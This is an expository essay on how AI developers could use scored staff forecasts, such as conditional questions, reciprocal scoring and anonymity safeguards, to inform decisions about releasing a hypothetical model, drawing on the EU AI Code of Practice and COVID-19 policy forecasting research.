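The social drawbacks are harder to measure. A market shows that managers are worse at predicting than they appear, and many of the people who bet lose. People also start hoping to win their bets, including bets that the company's product will hurt someone. The three authors differ on how strongly to warn companies against markets, but all prefer small experiments to a company-wide market. One option is the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates.

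Prediction markets at Microsoft did well at forecasting how long work would take and what outside reviewers would say about a product. The second result suggests that an AI developer's employees who have each worked on a different part of a model should be able to predict an outside evaluator's verdict on it.

### What AI developers already forecast

Google and Anthropic have internal markets where staff bet play money on things like when a team will finish a project, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. Anthropic also surveys staff about new models, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists one such survey among the tests of whether the model can do AI research.

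One of the survey questions about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was close to a forecasting question. Respondents had to say whether the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that one respondent never directly answered it. The question, as METR reports it, has an event and a deadline but doesn't name anyone to judge three months later whether the model could do the job. If it had, Anthropic could have scored the answers.

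European rules also call for some forecasting. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories define measurable levels of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories have discussed combining their estimates into an industry view.

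Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, though a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough. The chapter doesn't require them to ask staff for probabilities. It mentions anonymous staff surveys only as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture, and those surveys ask whether people feel comfortable raising concerns. But signatories must leave a safety margin that allows for the uncertainty in their risk assessments. The chapter's examples of what to consider include how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which a company can't know unless it has recorded forecasts and checked them.

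### Why "if we release" misleads

A hypothetical developer's board will decide on 1 March 2027 whether to release a model called M. The obvious question to ask staff is "If we release M, will there be a serious incident within six months?", which is void if the company doesn't release M. Even an honest, well-informed staff member could give a probability that is half the true risk of releasing M.

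Suppose there is a 30% chance that M is dangerous. Several tests remain, and they would probably expose a dangerous model, so the board has a 90% chance of releasing M if it is safe and a 20% chance if it is dangerous. A serious incident follows 2% of releases of safe models and 20% of releases of dangerous ones.

| | M is safe | M is dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 70% | 30% | 100% |
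| Probability of this and a release | 63% | 6% | 69% |
| Probability of this, a release and an incident | 1.26% | 1.20% | 2.46% |

The question counts only the 69% of cases that end in a release, so the right forecast is 2.46/69, or about 3.6%. If the company released M regardless of the tests, the risk would be

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%.

The 3.6% is lower because a release would be a sign that the tests had gone well. It is a fair estimate of how often this company's releases go wrong if the board keeps testing and acting on the results. If the board took the 3.6% as a reason to skip the remaining tests and release the model, the risk would be 7.4%.

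The effect can even make the riskier option look safer. Suppose that if the company keeps M for internal use, the chance of an incident is 1% if M is safe and 6% if it is dangerous. Release is then riskier for both kinds of model. But the board withholds mostly dangerous models, so the forecast chance of an incident is lower conditional on release than conditional on internal use.

| | M withheld | M released |
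|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the ordinary "if" question | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Risk if the choice ignores the tests | 2.5% | 7.4% |

Karger and colleagues describe the same problem in forecasts about mask mandates. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that a mandate saves lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

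Void questions also distort incentives when the forecast can affect the decision. Suppose a forecast pays $100 × (1 − squared error), a void question pays nothing, and the board will withhold M if the forecast exceeds 5%. An employee who believes the risk is 12%, and whose answer could tip the decision, earns nothing by saying so, because the board then withholds M and the question is void. By reporting 4%, they can expect about $89. If the scoring formula can only take points away, as the logarithmic score does, forecasters instead have an incentive to stop the release so that they aren't scored.

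### Three remedies and what they cost

The company can ask staff to assume that it releases M immediately, whatever the tests show, and that everything else stays the same. Forecasters then have no reason to treat the release as a sign that the tests went well. Karger and colleagues recommend this wording for government policies, and insist on "immediately" because a delay would force forecasters to guess what else might change in the meantime.

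The drawback is that the outcome can't settle the question. If the board releases M after good test results, the following six months show what happens after a release supported by the tests, but the question was about a release made regardless of them. The company therefore has to fall back on reciprocal scoring, which can reward shared mistakes.

Karger and colleagues compare the forecast under each policy with a plain forecast that assumes no particular policy. In the example, the plain forecast of an incident involving M is 4.0%, which already includes the chance that M is released. Subtracting it from the 7.4% forecast for release gives 3.4 percentage points, but the difference between releasing M and withholding it is 4.9 points. They also mention a version that adds a forecast assuming the policy is not implemented immediately, which suits a release decision better.

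A second remedy is to wait until the tests are finished, show forecasters everything the board will see, and ask the ordinary "if" question just before the decision. Their forecasts then reflect the evidence the board is acting on. If the final tests lower the chance that M is dangerous to 10%, the risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, whether the question is worded "if we release" or "assume that we release". If the board releases M, the outcome can also resolve the question.

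But this leaves staff only a few days, and the company has to show confidential papers to dozens of people. If one director gets a private briefing that the forecasters don't, some of the selection effect returns. The question is still void if the company withholds M, so employees whose warnings stop a release never find out whether they were right.

The third remedy is to decide some releases by lottery and score only the forecasts about those. Whether a model is released then doesn't depend on its test results, so the outcomes measure the risk directly, and employees can't affect whether their forecasts are scored by swaying the board. This is far too dangerous for a frontier model. In the example, about 16% of the models that the board would have withheld would cause a serious incident if a lottery released them. The company would also learn very little, because a developer that makes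 five release decisions a year and randomises one in twenty would get one result every four years on average.

Randomising makes more sense for small, reversible choices, such as which of two groups of low-risk customers gets a new feature first. For the release itself, the hypothetical developer could ask staff in mid-February for their forecasts assuming the model is released immediately, then ask again in the last days before the board meets.

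### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

Karger and colleagues tried the first remedy in the summer of 2020. They recruited two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records and asked them how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. The forecasters then gave new estimates for each of 13 policies, assuming the government immediately introduced it nationwide. Eleven were single measures, such as closing universities, and two were bundles. For five of the policies, including both bundles, the researchers also asked about deaths in 2021.

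The exercise lasted two weeks. Forecasters worked alone for the first four days, then shared evidence within their team. Their bonuses depended on reciprocal scoring.

The two teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Both the forecasters and later research put bans on large gatherings near the bottom. The forecasters thought a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save over 40,000 lives by the end of the year. That was less than the sum of their separate estimates for the three policies, which is sensible because a mask prevents fewer infections if people are staying at home.

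They ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single measure, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that their version was stricter than most that American states adopted.

The forecasters were less accurate about total deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. The error was more than twice the benefit they expected from the best bundle. They could still have ranked the policies correctly, but a government weighing lives saved against the harm from a lockdown needs to know how large the effect is as well as which policy ranks highest.

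Agreement between the teams is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both had read the same epidemiological models and were paid for matching each other. A bundle almost has to rank above the individual policies it contains, which raises the correlation even if neither team understands epidemics.

The study also can't show whether the wording worked, because all the forecasters answered the "immediate" version and there are no answers to an ordinary conditional to compare with theirs. A company could easily make this comparison by giving each version to a random half of its staff. If the answers barely differ, either staff expect the remaining tests to reveal little or they are ignoring the instruction.

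### Six questions about model M

The developer asks 60 employees who have worked on M or its safeguards to answer the questions. Their time costs $18,000, at two hours each and $150 an hour. An outside survey firm collects the answers and splits the panel at random into two halves. Forecasts close on 15 February 2027, except in the late round of question 3.

An outside auditor with access to the company's logs, and to its reports to regulators, will decide questions 2 to 4, and three named outsiders will vote on any case the auditor calls unclear. A serious incident is one in which a model's output or actions directly contribute to any of these:

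- a death or serious injury
- a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- the theft or unauthorised copying of a model's weights
- at least $10 million of damage or financial loss

These categories are close to those in the EU code, which gives companies two to 15 days to file a first report once they know their model was involved. An internal question can therefore use reports that outsiders can't see. The auditor also checks the logs for incidents that nobody reported.

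**Question 1** is about a test result. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets one risk level at the point where a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The developer adapts it:

> Will M, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, succeed in at least 50% of its attempts at the outside evaluator's 40 stored hacking challenges? Each challenge typically takes an expert eight hours, and M will get five attempts at each. The evaluator will start after forecasts close and will drop any challenge that appeared in M's training data. The evaluator's report, due on 25 February 2027, determines the answer. The question is void if fewer than 30 challenges remain or there is no report by 31 March.

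The answer should inform the board's belief about whether M needs stricter safeguards against criminal use. It arrives four days before the decision.

**Question 2** is about incidents:

> Will at least one serious incident involving any of the company's models begin between 1 March and 31 August 2027? The auditor's report of 30 November 2027 determines the answer. If the auditor cannot finish, a second named auditor has until 28 February 2028 to report. If neither reports, the question is void.

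This question should help the board judge how well the company's safeguards work in general. Because it covers every model, it doesn't become void if the company withholds M. The three months between the end of August and the report allow time for late discoveries.

**Question 3** is the conditional, and it comes as a pair:

> (a) If a coin toss on 1 March 2027, rather than the test results, leads the company to release M to all paying customers under version 3 of the release plan, what is the probability that a serious incident involving M begins by 31 August?
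>
> (b) If the coin toss instead leads the company to keep M for internal use until 31 August, what is the probability that a serious incident involving M begins by that date?

The coin toss in the question is hypothetical. It is there because an employee told to imagine a release "whatever the tests show" might picture a reckless management that would neglect other precautions too. On 26 February, the survey firm scores these answers against the median forecast of 20 outside forecasters who have read the same evidence. It voids the round if fewer than 15 of them reply.

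From 26 to 28 February, staff read the board's papers and answer again, with "if the company releases M" and "if it keeps M for internal use" in place of the coin toss. The auditor's November report settles whichever version matches the board's decision, and the other is void. If the board chooses something else, such as a release to a few customers, both are void. The board should consider the gap between (a) and (b) when judging how much danger the release itself would add.

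**Question 4** sets thresholds for severity:

> What will be the greatest harm from any single serious incident involving the company's models that begins between 1 March and 31 August 2027? Give probabilities that add up to 100%. If deaths and losses fall in different bands, the higher band counts. The auditor's report of 30 November determines the answer, with the same fallback and void rule as question 2.

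| Band | Deaths | Damage or losses |
|---|---|---|
| A (includes no incident) | 0 | Under $10 million |
| B | 1 to 9 | $10 million to under $100 million |
| C | 10 to 999 | $100 million to under $10 billion |
| D | 1,000 or more | $10 billion or more |

The answers should help the board judge how bad a failure could get and whether its emergency plans are adequate. They also provide a check on question 2, because the probabilities an employee gives for bands B to D can't add up to more than their probability of any serious incident.

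**Question 5** covers long-run risk and uses the shadowing method:

> (a) What is the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period? (b) What will the median answer to (a) be in the other half of the panel? The survey firm's count on 17 February 2027 determines the answer. If fewer than 20 people in that half reply, (b) is void.

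Only (b) is scored. Together, the answers should give the board a better idea of how worried its staff are and whether they know that others share the worry.

**Question 6** asks whether colleagues will become more worried:

> On 1 September 2027 the survey firm will put question 5(a) to the same people again, including any who have left. In the other half of the panel, will more people have raised their estimate since February than lowered it? The firm's count on 15 September determines the answer, and a tie counts as no. If fewer than 20 people in that half answer both times, the question is void.

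This should help the board judge whether bad news is coming. An employee who has seen a worrying result that few others know about has a reason to say yes, because the news will probably spread by September. Ordinary reciprocal scoring discourages people from using such private knowledge, but here using it can win a prize. Because employees forecast the other half's answers, they also can't win by changing their own.

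A high probability of a rise is not alarming by itself. Colleagues' median estimate of 10% might have an 80% chance of rising to 11% and a 20% chance of falling to 6%, which average 10%. But if most of the panel expects a rise and nobody can describe news that would cause a large fall, the board should ask what staff already know.

Before it sees any forecasts, the board should write down which answers would change its plans. It might decide to delay the release for two weeks of further tests if the gap in question 3 exceeds three percentage points. It can drop any question that has no such answer, or that staff have rated as having little value of information. A published cutoff tempts people to exaggerate, so it is better to use the median, which one employee among 60 can hardly move.

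### Staff who can change or leak the answer

Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes that a good contract should have an outcome anyone can check, a data source that will keep publishing, a subject too big for a trader to influence, and enough interest to attract traders. National employment figures do well on the first three criteria. Questions about one company's incidents do badly on the third, because a single employee can cause or hide an incident.

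If the company pays $20 for each point of the logarithmic score, an engineer on the incident team who gave question 2 a probability of 3% would lose about $70 if an incident occurred. Few people would conceal a serious accident to save $70, but more might if a promotion depended on their forecasting record. The company should therefore keep prizes small and leave the scores out of performance reviews.

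Someone who had forecast an incident could also cause one, for instance by leaking a model's weights. Staff who guard the weights and staff who detect and classify incidents are best placed to affect questions 2 to 4, so they should forecast without prizes. Directors shouldn't forecast at all, since they make the decision that question 3 is about. Managers could quietly hold back a bad report until forecasts have closed, so the company should fix the date of each report in advance.

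In an ordinary betting market, people who know the answer drive others away. Yagudin and colleagues repeat a story about the first season of the television show *Survivor*, when the production crew discovered a market on the winner and the market collapsed. This is less of a problem for a company, because it wants its insiders' knowledge and because nobody in a scored poll loses money to a better-informed colleague.

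Leaks are a bigger worry now that outsiders bet heavily on AI companies. The Information reported nearly $10 million of bets in one week on the release of an OpenAI model. In December 2025, four Polymarket accounts together made over $13,000 by correctly betting that the model would appear by 13 December. The Information says this added to suspicions that some traders have inside knowledge. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that OpenAI dismissed someone for using confidential information on prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that these sites have sometimes welcomed insiders, on the grounds that their bets carry useful information.

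Staff forecasts are valuable to a trader. An employee who saw that colleagues gave M a 90% chance of reaching the threshold in question 1 could bet that its release would be delayed. The company should therefore show results to the panel only after the board has announced its decision, and ban staff from betting on its products elsewhere. The late round of question 3 is the riskiest, because 60 people read the board's papers. If that is too many, the company can run the round with 20 of them, though the median will be noisier.

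### Anonymity in small groups

Yagudin and colleagues note that an anonymous bet is a safer way to give bad news than speaking up, but that making anonymity credible takes extra work. Removing names is not enough. Suppose a team of five gives an average risk of 8%, one person leaves, and the remaining four repeat their answers, which average 3%. Anyone who sees both figures can work out that the person who left had said

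5 × 8% − 4 × 3% = 28%.

The survey firm should therefore give the company medians instead of averages, and only for groups of at least ten. If two groups differ by only a few people, it should not report on both. To score forecasts over several months, the firm has to know who made them, so it gives each employee a code, keeps the list of names and pays the prizes itself. The company should not announce the winners, because naming the best forecaster on question 2 would reveal roughly what that person had forecast. Written reasons can also reveal who wrote them, so the firm can paraphrase them.

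These rules can hide the most important answers. Suppose the nine people who tried to break M's safeguards all put the risk of release at 20%, and the other 51 employees all say 3%. The overall median is 3%, and the team is too small for the firm to report separately. The company could agree with such teams beforehand that the firm will tell the board whether their median is above or below everyone else's. It could also ask the team for a joint estimate, if its members are willing to put their names to one.

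Anonymity also makes it easy for staff to answer 90% in protest. Scoring discourages this on most questions, but not on question 5(a). For that question, the board should look at the distribution of answers as well as the median, provided the firm groups the answers coarsely enough to protect individuals' anonymity.

A forecast is a poor way to report a specific danger. Yagudin and colleagues argue that if an employee knows something important and has no credible way to tell management, the company has a problem that small prizes won't solve. Someone who knows that a colleague falsified a test result on M needs a person to tell and protection from retaliation. The EU code lists both among the signs of a healthy risk culture, along with evidence that the company acts on such reports.
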